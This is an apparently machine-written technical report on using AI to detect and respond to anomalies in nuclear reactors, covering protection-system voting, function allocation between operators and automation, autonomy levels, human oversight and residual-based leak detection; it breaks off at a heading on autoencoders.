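# Automatic AI responses to anomalies in nuclear reactors: dividing the work with human operators and arguing the safety case

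## How reactors are protected today and what AI would add

One set of automatic equipment keeps a nuclear power plant steady during normal operation, and a separate set shuts it down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Operators in a control room supervise both and handle most situations between normal operation and shutdown. Engineers are studying whether software trained on plant data could take over some of this work by detecting problems before the plant reaches any limit and acting without waiting for an operator.

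### Heat, and why it continues after shutdown

Most power reactors run on uranium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Power stays level when, on average, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. Control rods contain neutron-absorbing materials such as boron, so pushing the rods into the core leaves fewer neutrons to split nuclei, and power falls. Coolant, ordinary water in most plants, flows past the fuel and carries away the heat to make steam for a turbine.

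Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier power and falls to a little over 1 per cent after an hour and roughly half a per cent after a day. In a reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power supplies for cooling, and decay heat melted three cores.

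A reactor's safe state, a condition that the plant can hold without further hazard, usually requires it to be both shut down *and* cooled, whereas many machines are safe once switched off. Any software that acts on the plant has to account for this, because stopping everything is not always harmless.

### The control system and the protection system

The control system continuously makes small corrections to keep power, temperature and pressure at their intended values. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, it moves control rods, adjusts the valves that feed water to the steam generators, and runs heaters and sprays in the pressuriser, the tank that sets the pressure of the coolant circuit.

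The protection system may go for months without acting. It compares measurements such as neutron level, coolant pressure and steam generator water level with fixed values called setpoints, and it trips the reactor (shuts it down rapidly) when one of them crosses its setpoint. Operators can also trip the reactor manually. In most pressurised water reactors, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current to the latches, and the rods fall into the core in two or three seconds. A loss of electricity also releases the rods and so shuts the reactor down.

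Designers place each setpoint well short of the condition they want to avoid. For the high-power setpoint, they calculate how far power could rise before it damages the fuel, then subtract allowances for instrument error and for the delay between the measurement and the control rods entering the core. A typical high-power setpoint is about 109 per cent of full power.

The protection system also starts emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks and pressure drops, pumps inject water containing boron. Tanks under gas pressure empty into the circuit without a signal once its pressure falls below theirs. Some newer designs rely even less on people. Changjiang 3, a Hualong One unit that entered service on Hainan, China, in September 2026, has a tank of 2,400 tonnes of water that can cool the reactor for 72 hours with no outside power and nobody at the controls, according to 孙 (2026), in *华能昌江核电二期项目3号机组投运，“华龙一号”批量化建设再落关键子*.

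Reactors have had automatic protection since the first one, Chicago Pile-1. On the morning of 2 December 1942, an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile because its builders had set the limit too low. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction that afternoon. This was an early example of a spurious action, an automatic action taken when none was needed. Designers today rely on automation even more. In many countries they assume that operators do nothing useful in the first half-hour or so of an accident, and they size the automatic systems to handle that period without them.

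### Two out of four

A single instrument can fail to signal a trip when one is needed, or signal one when nothing is wrong. Plants therefore measure each important quantity through several redundant channels, each with its own sensor, electronics and power supply, and combine the results by vote. Under the common two-out-of-four rule, the reactor trips when at least two of the four channels signal a trip.

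The arithmetic shows why designers like this rule. Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of staying silent on a demand, which is an occasion on which the plant needs the protection system to act, and that the channels fail independently. The system then fails only if three or four channels stay silent together:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is 4 failures in a million demands. Suppose each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly calling for a trip while the plant is healthy. A spurious trip needs at least two such errors at once, which has a probability of about 6 in 10,000. Other rules lower one of these probabilities but raise the other.

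| Channels needed for a trip | No trip on a demand | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

With four channels, technicians can also take one out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three system behind them.

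This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that one channel failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables all four channels together, such as a shared design error. The system's chance of failing on a demand then rises to about 5 in 10,000, more than a hundred times the figure above, and adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would hardly help. Four copies of one learned model would have the same weakness, because they share every learned mistake.

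### Defence in depth

Reactor protection is one layer of defence in depth, the principle that designers provide successive safeguards, as independent as they can make them, so that no single failure leads to a release of radioactivity. The usual international scheme has five levels. The first is sound design and construction, which prevent disturbances. The second is control and monitoring, which detect disturbances that still occur and bring the plant back to normal. The third is the protection system and emergency cooling, which deal with the accidents that designers foresaw. The fourth consists of measures to contain a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the site. The radioactive material sits inside a series of physical barriers: the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the walls of the coolant circuit and the containment building.

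Software that responds to early signs of trouble fits best at the second level, where it can keep some disturbances from growing large enough to need a trip. If it acts wrongly, it can create a disturbance that the third level has to handle, which is one reason designers keep the protection system independent of the control system.

### What changes when a learned model acts

An anomaly is plant behaviour that departs from what is expected, whether or not the plant has reached a safety limit. For example, if the coolant circuit of a pressurised water reactor has a small leak, the control system pumps in more water to keep the pressuriser level normal. The plant stays far from any setpoint, and the only sign of the leak is that more water enters the circuit than leaves by the usual route. An attentive operator may notice this, but a fixed limit on pressuriser level will not detect the leak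 until the pumps can no longer replace the lost water.

Engineers can write a rule for that case, and plants routinely carry out water balances to find leaks. Machine learning appeals to engineers for the many cases where nobody has written a rule. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) defines machine learning as the ability of computer systems to get better at a task through exposure to data, without being explicitly programmed for it. It gives the example of a system that uses a plant's instrument readings to predict which kind of disturbance is under way.

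The most common form of machine learning is supervised learning. An algorithm first adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples, such as "pump fault", "sensor drift" or "normal". The model then classifies new, unlabelled data. It does not have to keep learning once in service. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), restricted the trials in its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) to models without continuous learning.

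A model that only displays its conclusion is advisory. Once it can also command equipment, it becomes part of an AI function, meaning the learned model and the specific plant actions it may take. Letting a model command equipment changes three things that engineers could previously take for granted.

An AI model learns its behaviour from data. If each of four channels either calls for a trip or does not, there are sixteen possible combinations. Eleven trip the reactor and five do not, and an engineer can list them all on one page. A model with fifty inputs, each rounded to just ten levels, has 10⁵⁰ possible combinations, even ignoring how the inputs change over time. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these, and good behaviour at two tested points does not guarantee good behaviour between them.

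The requirements for machine-learning software are also incomplete. "Trip above 109 per cent power" is a complete instruction that a tester can check equipment against, but "recognise abnormal behaviour of the feedwater system" does not define what counts as abnormal. If someone could define that completely, there would be little need for machine learning. The training examples take the place of the missing specification, so if they omit a kind of abnormal behaviour, the requirements omit it too.

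Finally, AI failures are harder to list in advance. A simple comparator can stick, drift or lose power, and engineers can trace the effect of each. A learned model can run as designed, on healthy hardware, and still give a wrong output because the plant has entered a condition unlike any in the training data. ONR notes that AI may bring different failure modes and that there is no consensus yet on how to assure it. An earlier ONR trial, which the 2026 document quotes, found that a different level of noise in the data could be enough to make an AI system's output worse.

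Fixed logic also has limits. A setpoint is easy to analyse because it responds only to conditions that designers thought of, and only once those conditions have become serious. Plants may want to go beyond fixed logic to save money as well as to improve safety. Muhlheim and colleagues point to large savings in operating and maintenance costs as a reason for plants to want automation and autonomy. A reviewer should ask whether a proposal offers better safety or lower costs.

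Owners must answer such questions in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. For a conventional trip, the claim might be that the reactor shuts down before the fuel overheats if a coolant pump stops. The argument runs from the pump's behaviour to the setpoint to the fall of the rods, and the evidence consists of calculations, equipment tests and timed rod drops. British practice also requires owners to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and ONR applies the same test to systems containing AI. With a learned model, the step from measurement to decision no longer follows a short rule that a reviewer can read.

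### AI in operating plants in late 2026

Nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly, though mostly for office work. Suppliers offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States during 2026, and most plants accepted, according to *IEEE Spectrum* reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The best-known products are language models that search documents and give the results to people. They are not involved in operating the plant.

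In August 2026, the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), a typical AI product for nuclear plants. One of its two assistants answers questions from regulatory guides and industry standards, and the other finds records of how plants dealt with similar past events (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. Nuclearn, a competitor with more than 65 US partners, sells tools for searching plant records and preparing regulatory filings.

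A third NIVA assistant comes closer to handling anomalies. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) described it as drawing up troubleshooting plans for degraded components or system conditions. In March, Austin scheduled it for the second quarter of the year, but it was still in development in August. Even when finished, it will produce a plan for people to carry out.

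Other tools work on numbers instead of text. Nuclear Engineering International reported that machine learning supports fuel reload design and fuel cycle management, both planning tasks, at Constellation's Peach Bottom and Limerick plants. Changjiang 3 has a management system with built-in AI that brings together work orders, defect reports and equipment isolations and monitors the unit's condition. 孙 does not describe it taking any control action.

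The nearest thing to an exception is a product line that China General Nuclear Power Group released in November 2025, with a loop running from "perception" through analysis and decision to "execution". *CNNC releases a new generation of nuclear power "digital brain"* (GMT8 Press, 2025) gives few details, and its headline names the wrong company. It lists fault warning, monitoring and decision support as functions. The 33 reactor units it mentions use the older Harmony control system, on which the new products build, and it identifies no unit where the AI acts.

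A general search in late 2026, followed by one focused on China, found no operating power reactor in which a learned model acts on the plant. Such a reactor may exist, because the search did not extend to Russia or South Korea. The result fits what specialists report. Muhlheim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all use of AI at nuclear plants was in applications unrelated to safety, and in April 2026 ONR still knew of only limited operational examples, particularly where AI supports safety-related functions.

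Researchers have long studied AI control of reactors. *Self-teaching neural network learns difficult reactor control problem*, a conference abstract that appears to date from 1989, describes a network that learned to control an unstable reactor configuration by trying control movements and receiving a penalty whenever power or fuel temperature left its limits. More recently, Idaho National Laboratory and its partners automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, while the reactor's own safety systems kept full control. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports that Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are also working on automated reactor control.

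People in the industry disagree, at least implicitly, about how far AI's role will grow. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects AI to make no decisions about plant operation in the short or long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). That forecast suits his business, which sells document assistants. ONR, by contrast, ran its trials partly to support a gradual move towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences if they fail. It started with reading weld radiographs and sorting radioactive waste.

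## Dividing the work between automation and operators

Responding to a single anomaly can take a dozen actions, such as noticing that a pump is vibrating, working out why, lowering reactor power, starting a standby pump, and sending someone to look. Software may suit only some of these actions, so engineers assign them one by one, a process called function allocation. Each action can go to an operator, conventional automatic equipment that follows fixed rules, an AI function, or a combination in which software proposes and a person approves.

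### Four tests for each action

Engineers first check whether an operator would have enough time to act, because if not, the task can't be assigned to a person. They compare the time available, from when a usable sign of trouble reaches the control room to the last moment at which the action would still work, with the time a person needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, bases the time available on engineering models of the fault and the time needed on simulation, observation or task analysis, which breaks a job into steps.

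Engineers then ask whether they can write the right response as a rule. If they can, fixed logic can carry it out and a reviewer can read it. Adelard, a consultancy that studied the question for the UK regulator ONR, considers conventional software or hardware the more likely choice whenever a simple procedure can determine the correct decision (*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026)). The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) likewise say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that the technology should be as simple as possible, so that people can analyse how it fails.

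Together, the answers on time and specification suggest a starting allocation.

| Is there time for a person? | Can engineers specify the response? | Starting allocation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Conventional automatic equipment |
| No | No | Trip the reactor, or redesign the plant to gain time; consider an AI function only if a wrong action would do little harm |
| Yes | Yes | Conventional automation, or an operator with a written procedure |
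| Yes | No | An operator, with AI supplying information or advice |

People tend to forget that redesigning the plant can give operators more time to respond. A bigger water tank, for example, can extend the time available from two minutes to two hours, so the response no longer has to be automated. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, an earlier edition of the American standard on operator response times included criteria for deciding when a design change removes the need for an automatic action.

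How much freedom an operator or automatic system should have depends on the consequences of its actions and whether they can be reversed. Engineers have to consider missing actions, which call for a backup, separately from wrong actions, which call for limits on what the equipment can do or for someone's approval beforehand. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Where failure would be serious, they ask whether anyone can check the output before it is used. There is time for a thorough check when an AI tool helps to design a safety system. There may not be time when an AI-optimised algorithm controls equipment, so either the algorithm has to work or a more robust system has to protect against its failures.

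The consequences can also be indirect. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The system controls nothing and has no safety role, but if its advice is poor, the turbine and the reactor trip more often, which places more demands on the protection system than its designers wanted.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. If a power reduction proves unnecessary, an operator can raise power again, and the plant loses only some output. Boron injected into the coolant takes hours to dilute, and nobody can recover radioactive gas vented from a containment building. Some actions are reversible only for a while. Closing a cooling valve by mistake does no harm if someone reopens it before the equipment behind it overheats. When an action is hard to undo and could cause harm, getting an operator's approval is worth the delay, provided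 that the plant can safely wait.

### The 30-minute rule

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects automatic equipment to start the safety systems when a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes, and to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help. Safety analysts say that operators get no credit for this period, meaning that the analysis may not rely on anything they do during it.

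Suppose the plant needs a safety system at 10:00 and an alarm alerts the crew at 10:01. Analysts estimate that the crew will take 12 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The analysts still cannot count on manual action in the safety case before 10:31, 30 minutes after the alarm. If the estimate were 40 minutes, the earliest time would be 10:41. If the action itself takes 5 minutes, the crew finishes at 10:36 or 10:46, and the analysts must show that the plant could wait until then.

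Regulators count the 30 minutes from different points. ONR's guide counts from when the indication reaches the operators, whereas the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) counts from the initiating event. If a fault takes ten minutes to show up in the control room, designers following the British rule must ensure that the plant needs no operator action for 40 minutes after the fault. Under the WENRA rule they must ensure this for only 30 minutes, so the crew may have to act 20 minutes after the indication. ONR may be moving towards the WENRA position, since the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) counts about 30 minutes "from the fault", though it allows exceptions with suitable justification. The starting point matters most for faults that show up late, which are also the faults a learned detector would be most useful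 for.

For work outside the control room, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as an example of a suitable minimum. ONR does not use that figure. When the control room sends someone to a valve, ONR wants analysts to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, then add the time it takes to pass on the instruction, walk there and do the job.

The thirty-minute rule exists to make designers provide systems large enough to cope without operators. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms at once and not yet sure what has happened. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of operators, and that any such analysis would give a different answer for each event and each plant.

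That premise explains the exceptions. ONR accepts that a crane driver could respond to an alarm in much less than half an hour, because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. The half hour does not restart each time new information arrives during an accident. The rule covers the accidents that designers planned for, whereas probabilistic analyses, which estimate how often accidents would happen, use best estimates of operators' timing.

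The rule still allows operators to start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and to try to restore one that has failed. But they must not be able to switch off a safety system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. An AI function should have no more power than the operators, since it would be odd to let a learned model override the protection system when an experienced crew cannot.

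The current American standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed in October 2024. It covers how plants identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions that have a deadline. Its predecessor, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specified the time a design had to allow before a safety analysis could take credit for an operator's action. Those intervals were design minimums, partly intended to avoid overburdening operators, and GlobalSpec's summary of an earlier edition warns against using them as actual response times in procedures or training.

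Both countries' rules favour automatic equipment for fast actions, but fixed logic already meets that need for the accidents that designers foresaw, so neither rule is an argument for machine learning. Most of the anomalies that interest AI developers occur earlier, before any demand on the protection system. The 30-minute rule does not strictly apply at that stage, and engineers have to do their own timing analysis. The reasoning behind the rule is still useful there. The first minutes of a disturbance confuse people because the readings are unusual and changing quickly, and a learned model is also least reliable when readings are unusual.

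### Four levels of autonomy

Once engineers have decided to involve AI in an action, they need to specify how much it will do. Adelard proposes four autonomy levels. At the *information* level, the AI presents data and operators interpret it. At the *advice* level, it suggests actions and operators must actively accept each one. With *limited control*, it takes simple, narrow actions without authorisation, such as moving one actuator or adjusting a setting up to a fixed limit, but an operator can intervene or veto. With *full autonomy*, it plans and carries out complex sequences across several connected systems, probably with limited oversight.

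Each level of autonomy has different risks. An AI system that only provides information can leave out something critical, which is harder to notice than a wrong number. If the system gives advice, operators may accept bad advice on a hard case because its advice on easy cases was good, or ignore a real alarm after too many false ones. A system with limited control may overreact to noise and move a valve back and forth when nothing in the plant has changed. For full autonomy, Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the possible sequences of actions, let alone identify the safe ones. Without knowing which sequences are safe, a monitor could react only after the plant had reached a bad condition. Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods for levels up to limited control before attempting anything higher.

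The scheme resembles the one in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has four levels. In the first two, insight and collaboration, a human decides with the machine's help. In the third, operation, the machine decides under human supervision, and in the fourth, full autonomy, it decides without human intervention.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which control-room researchers still use, divides work into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The paper gives a ten-point scale for choosing an action. At level 1 the person gets no help, and at level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it allows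 a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person.

| Adelard | NRC plan | Nearest points on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Insight | 1 |
| Advice | Collaboration | 2 to 5 |
| Limited control | Operation | 6 or 7 |
| Full autonomy | Full autonomy | 7 to 10 |

Adelard's levels match the ten-point scale only loosely, because they combine how much of the plant the AI can affect with how independent it is of the operator. A model that adjusts one small valve without informing anyone has limited control in Adelard's terms but comes near the top of the ten-point scale. If a model plans an entire cooldown and then waits for approval, it is only at level 5 on that scale, although the plan is as complicated as any Adelard envisages under full autonomy. Besides the level,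 reviewers therefore need to know which equipment the function can move and how far, and what the operator can do before, during and after each movement.

### In command, in the loop and on the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's position instead of the machine's. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action, or each key action, before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes current usage in much the same way. Adelard adds "human in command", which it treats as the tightest arrangement. Under this arrangement, the AI acts only when asked, and only on specified tasks.

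Adelard credits the three terms to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems but does not use the terms. They appear together in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, but with somewhat different meanings from Adelard's. In the guidelines, a human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it. This authority is compatible with either of the other arrangements. For example, a plant's managers can be in command of a function that operators supervise on the loop, because the managers decide in which conditions the function may be switched on.

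Adelard considers in-the-loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear use, with in-command for more critical applications or while staff are getting used to a new system. This is sensible for most decisions that take minutes or hours. But Adelard concedes that in-the-loop may not suit rapid decisions, and its own limited-control level describes someone on the loop. If an action has to start within seconds, a person can approve it only by reflex. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts oversight as meaningful only when a person's active involvement improves the decisions. An approval button that operators have to press before they can understand the situation does not meet this standard, and it slows the response.

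The case against keeping a person in the loop is strongest for microreactors, very small units that developers hope to install at mines, military bases and isolated settlements. Some would have no crew on site, so waiting for approval would mean depending on a communications link. Bye (2026) writes from the Halden project, a long-running international programme of control-room research in Norway. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, he thinks full autonomy might be acceptable for a plant underground in a remote place, or on the moon, because the decision should depend on the worst that could happen and who would be nearby. He expects the requirement for human oversight to remain for ordinary industrial plants.

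Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that the NRC's proposed rule for microreactors, Part 57, anticipates autonomous operation. They work for MSBAI, a Californian company already developing an AI system for this market among others, and they acknowledge that several parts of the reactor application are still research targets. In their design, the learned models only propose actions. Fixed rules check these against hard limits, and validated physics calculations have final authority. People still set the constraints, approve consequential actions and can override the system.

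An unstaffed site does not necessarily need a learned model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that a system can be autonomous without AI. A small reactor that shuts itself down and cools by natural circulation when it loses contact with its operators would need neither a crew nor a model to reach a safe state. AI might still keep such a plant running through minor disturbances, which is a commercial benefit. This report covers the rules on remote operation and staffing later, with the regulators' reviews.

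### What stays with people

Some tasks stay with people even where software would be quick enough. One is setting the operating envelope, the range of plant conditions in which an AI function may act, because an envelope that the function could widen would not limit it. British licence conditions require the operating company to derive its operating limits from a safety case, and ONR's draft principles allow changes to the configuration of a safety system only through secured provisions under strict administrative control. Grosvenor and colleagues, writing as developers, make the same division. They use learned models to search for safe actions because the models are quick, but say the standard of safety has to come from outside the models.

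People are also needed to resolve conflicts between goals. On a freezing night, the grid may need a plant's output even though a deteriorating pump is a reason to shut the plant down. Finding a leak sooner may mean sending a worker into a room with a higher radiation level. A learned model will resolve such a conflict according to what its training rewarded, whether or not anyone intended that balance. Adelard warns that goals written for autonomous systems are especially prone to omissions, including ones that any human reader would fill in correctly.

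Some situations fall outside every procedure. Bye expects that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, so he wants people present. But he also asks whether operators who have only watched for years could still step in, which has to be tested in experiments on crews.

People should decide whether to restart a reactor after a trip, because a trip is evidence that something went wrong and someone has to find out what. Under ONR's draft principles, safety system actions and their alarms should not reset themselves, even if the original fault has gone away. People can still make the wrong decision. In February 1983, the automatic trip failed at Salem 1 in New Jersey, but operators happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. Nobody noticed the failure, and the plant restarted. Three days later the automatic trip failed again. The NRC afterwards required American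 plants to review every trip systematically. Software that compared the sequence of signals with the expected one might well have caught the first failure, so AI could usefully inform the people deciding whether to restart.

The time available for a task does not always determine whether it is automated. American plants must be able to assess the situation and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available, half the 30 minutes during which British designers do not rely on operator action. Yet a named person at the plant still makes the decision, because a declaration prompts public authorities to act and may lead to an evacuation, which itself injures people. Officials outside the plant also need someone who can answer their questions.

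Accountability is the last of these tasks, and no technical improvement will change it. Under the first of ONR's fundamental principles, the holder of a British nuclear site licence has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it to a supplier or anyone else. Responsibility within the organisation is less clear. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC observe that when a machine makes decisions, the human may or may not be responsible for its behaviour, which has large implications for how regulators license operators. It would be unfair to blame an operator for an action that ended before anyone could have judged it. Responsibility for such an action fits better with the people who approved the function and set its envelope, and the licensee should record this before switching the function on.

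Plants also have to design these human tasks, because the tasks left over after automation seldom make a workable job. Bye wants designers to settle the human role "from day one", then test it in simulated conditions. The NRC does a human-factors review when a modification could affect safety by changing what people do, in what order or how quickly.

### A failed pump and a slow leak

Two examples show how the tests work in practice. All the figures in them are illustrative.

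Suppose a pressurised water reactor is at full power when one of its two feedwater pumps stops. The other pump can supply 60 per cent of full flow, but the steam generators keep boiling water at the full rate, so their water level falls. If they hold enough water above the trip setpoint for 24 seconds of boiling at full power, the 40 per cent shortfall uses it up in 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60 seconds, and the protection system then trips the reactor.

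To avoid the trip, the plant has to bring power down to 60 per cent before using up that margin. Suppose that power can fall steadily to that level over 90 seconds. The shortfall averages 20 per cent during the reduction, which uses up 0.2 × 90 = 18 of the 24 seconds' worth of water. The other 6 last 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 seconds, so the reduction must begin within 15 seconds of the pump stopping. Beginning at 30 seconds would only postpone the trip from 60 seconds to about 68. (The sum ignores the way boiling water swells and shrinks, which complicates level measurement in a real steam generator.)

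The reactor trips before an operator can respond, which takes about 90 seconds: 20 to take in the alarms, 40 to confirm which pump has stopped and 30 to start reducing power.

In the second example, the coolant circuit of the same plant leaks 1 kilogram of water a second. Pumps replace the loss from a tank with 7,200 kilograms to spare, which gives two hours to find and isolate the leak.

| Test | Failed feedwater pump | Slow leak |
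|---|---|---|
| Time available | 15 seconds; an operator needs 90 | 2 hours |
| If nobody acts | The reactor trips safely but loses about a day's output | The spare water runs out and the plant has to shut down |
| If the action is wrong | Power falls for no reason | Closing the wrong valve could cut off cooling to the coolant pumps' seals and cause a bigger leak |
| Can operators undo it? | Yes, within hours | Only if they notice before the seals suffer damage |
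| Can engineers specify the response? | Yes | Only in part, because the leak could be in several places |

The pump failure needs an automatic response, but not a learned one. "If a feedwater pump stops while power is above 60 per cent, reduce power to 60 per cent" is a complete rule. Many plants already have this kind of logic, called a runback. The operators are only formally on the loop, since nobody can properly consider whether to veto the response in 15 seconds. The safety case should rely on the independent trip at 60 seconds and take no credit for operator action.

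A learned model is more worth considering when the pump gradually delivers less water, with no clear signal and several possible causes. Engineers might then let the automatic function lower power to 60 per cent at the set rate, but never raise it. The function would sometimes reduce power when nothing was wrong. If each spurious reduction cuts output by 40 per cent for two hours, it loses the equivalent of 0.8 hours at full power, while a trip loses 24 hours. The function would therefore save more output than it lost as long as it caused fewer than 30 spurious reductions for every trip it prevented. That limit is too high for a safety criterion, because every unnecessary reduction also disturbs the plant and gives the crew a reason to stop trusting the function.

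AI helps most with the leak by detecting it early. Suppose a learned detector flags the missing water after 5 minutes. If we borrow ONR's 30 minutes as a cautious allowance for diagnosis, the crew has a plan at 35 minutes. A worker then takes 15 minutes to reach the valve and 20 to check and close it, finishing at 70 minutes with 50 to spare. Without the detector, the crew might not learn of the leak until a routine water balance an hour after it started, and the same steps would end at 125 minutes, five minutes too late. Letting the AI close the valve itself would save time that isn't needed and add the risk of closing the wrong one, so the AI should advise and keep a human in the loop.

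That allocation works only while the leak stays small. At 4 kilograms a second, a full tank would last 30 minutes, but diagnosing and isolating the leak takes 65. The procedure therefore needs a rule that operators stop looking and shut the reactor down if nobody has found the leak once the estimated time left falls below 65 minutes.

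## Detecting an anomaly in plant data

The crew in the leak example had time to act because a detector flagged the missing water after five minutes. Such detectors compare instrument readings with expected values and raise an alarm when the two differ by too much for too long. Engineers have used this method for decades, with and without machine learning. The main difficulties are deciding how large a difference should trigger the alarm and working out afterwards whether the plant or the instrument was at fault.

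### From readings to an alarm

Most detectors follow a sequence of steps that NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* set out in 2006. A model takes a set of measurements and produces a best estimate of each one. Subtracting the estimate from the measurement gives a residual, and decision logic tests whether the residuals differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

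Plant recordings contain gaps, outliers and noise, and instruments report at different rates. Before looking for anomalies, software has to repair or discard bad values and put all the readings on a common time scale. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, warn that a model trained on evenly spaced readings may fail to recognise the same pattern when the spacing varies. Engineers usually also scale the signals to a common range, so that one measured in thousands doesn't outweigh one measured in tenths.

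Cleaning plant data can remove evidence of a fault. Filling a gap with a straight line between the readings on either side does little harm in an archive, but a live detector doesn't yet have the reading after the gap, and the gap itself may be the first sign of a failing transmitter.

In the leak example, the residual is the imbalance in the water balance, which should be zero in steady running. Suppose, for illustration, that flowmeter noise makes the residual vary from second to second with a standard deviation of 3 kilograms a second. That noise would hide a leak of 1 kilogram a second. To give no more than one false alarm in about 15 years, an alarm on single readings would need a threshold near 18 kilograms a second.

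The cumulative-sum test finds small, lasting changes by adding up the residuals:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here rₜ is the residual at second t, Sₜ is the running total, and h is the total that triggers the alarm. The test subtracts an allowance, k, every second so that harmless fluctuations don't build up. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long quiet spell from hiding a later leak. With k = 0.5 and h = 150, the leak adds 1 kg each second and the allowance subtracts 0.5 kg, so the total reaches h in about five minutes. False alarms still occur only about once in 15 years, provided that the noise in each second is independent of the noise before it.

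According to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022), chemical engineering undergraduates learn this test. Combined with a water balance, the test matches the learned detector's five minutes in the earlier example. Anyone proposing a learned model should show how it compares with a method this simple.

The cumulative sum usually responds only to a deviation that persists, because one odd reading rarely takes the total over the limit. Other detectors need a separate persistence rule, such as ten consecutive seconds above the threshold. Decision logic can also have more than one threshold. For checking instruments, NRC describes one limit beyond which staff schedule a sensor for calibration and a wider one beyond which they treat it as inoperable.

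### Three ways to predict a reading

A fixed limit uses the same expected range in all conditions. At PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor, radiation near the top of the pool rises and falls with reactor power. A reading that is normal at full power would be a clear anomaly when the reactor is almost shut down, but a limit set high enough to allow for full power would miss it. Physics models and learned models avoid this problem. A physics model calculates the expected reading from equations, while a learned model infers it from past data.

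| Method | Source of the expected value | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A constant | A reviewer can check it in a minute | Ignores what the rest of the plant is doing |
| Physics model | Equations, such as a balance of water or heat | Works in conditions nobody has recorded, if the equations hold | Someone has to know the equations and keep their values up to date |
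| Learned model | Patterns in past normal data | Captures relationships nobody has written down | Unreliable in conditions unlike the training data |

Learned models can also detect errors that redundant instruments share. If four identical thermometers drift together, their average drifts too, and comparing them does not reveal the error. A model that estimates temperature from pressure, flow and power can still expose it. Partly for this reason, the NRC found that such models seemed to be the preferred kind. However, they need training data that is free of errors and covers the plant's future operating range.

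### Autoencoders

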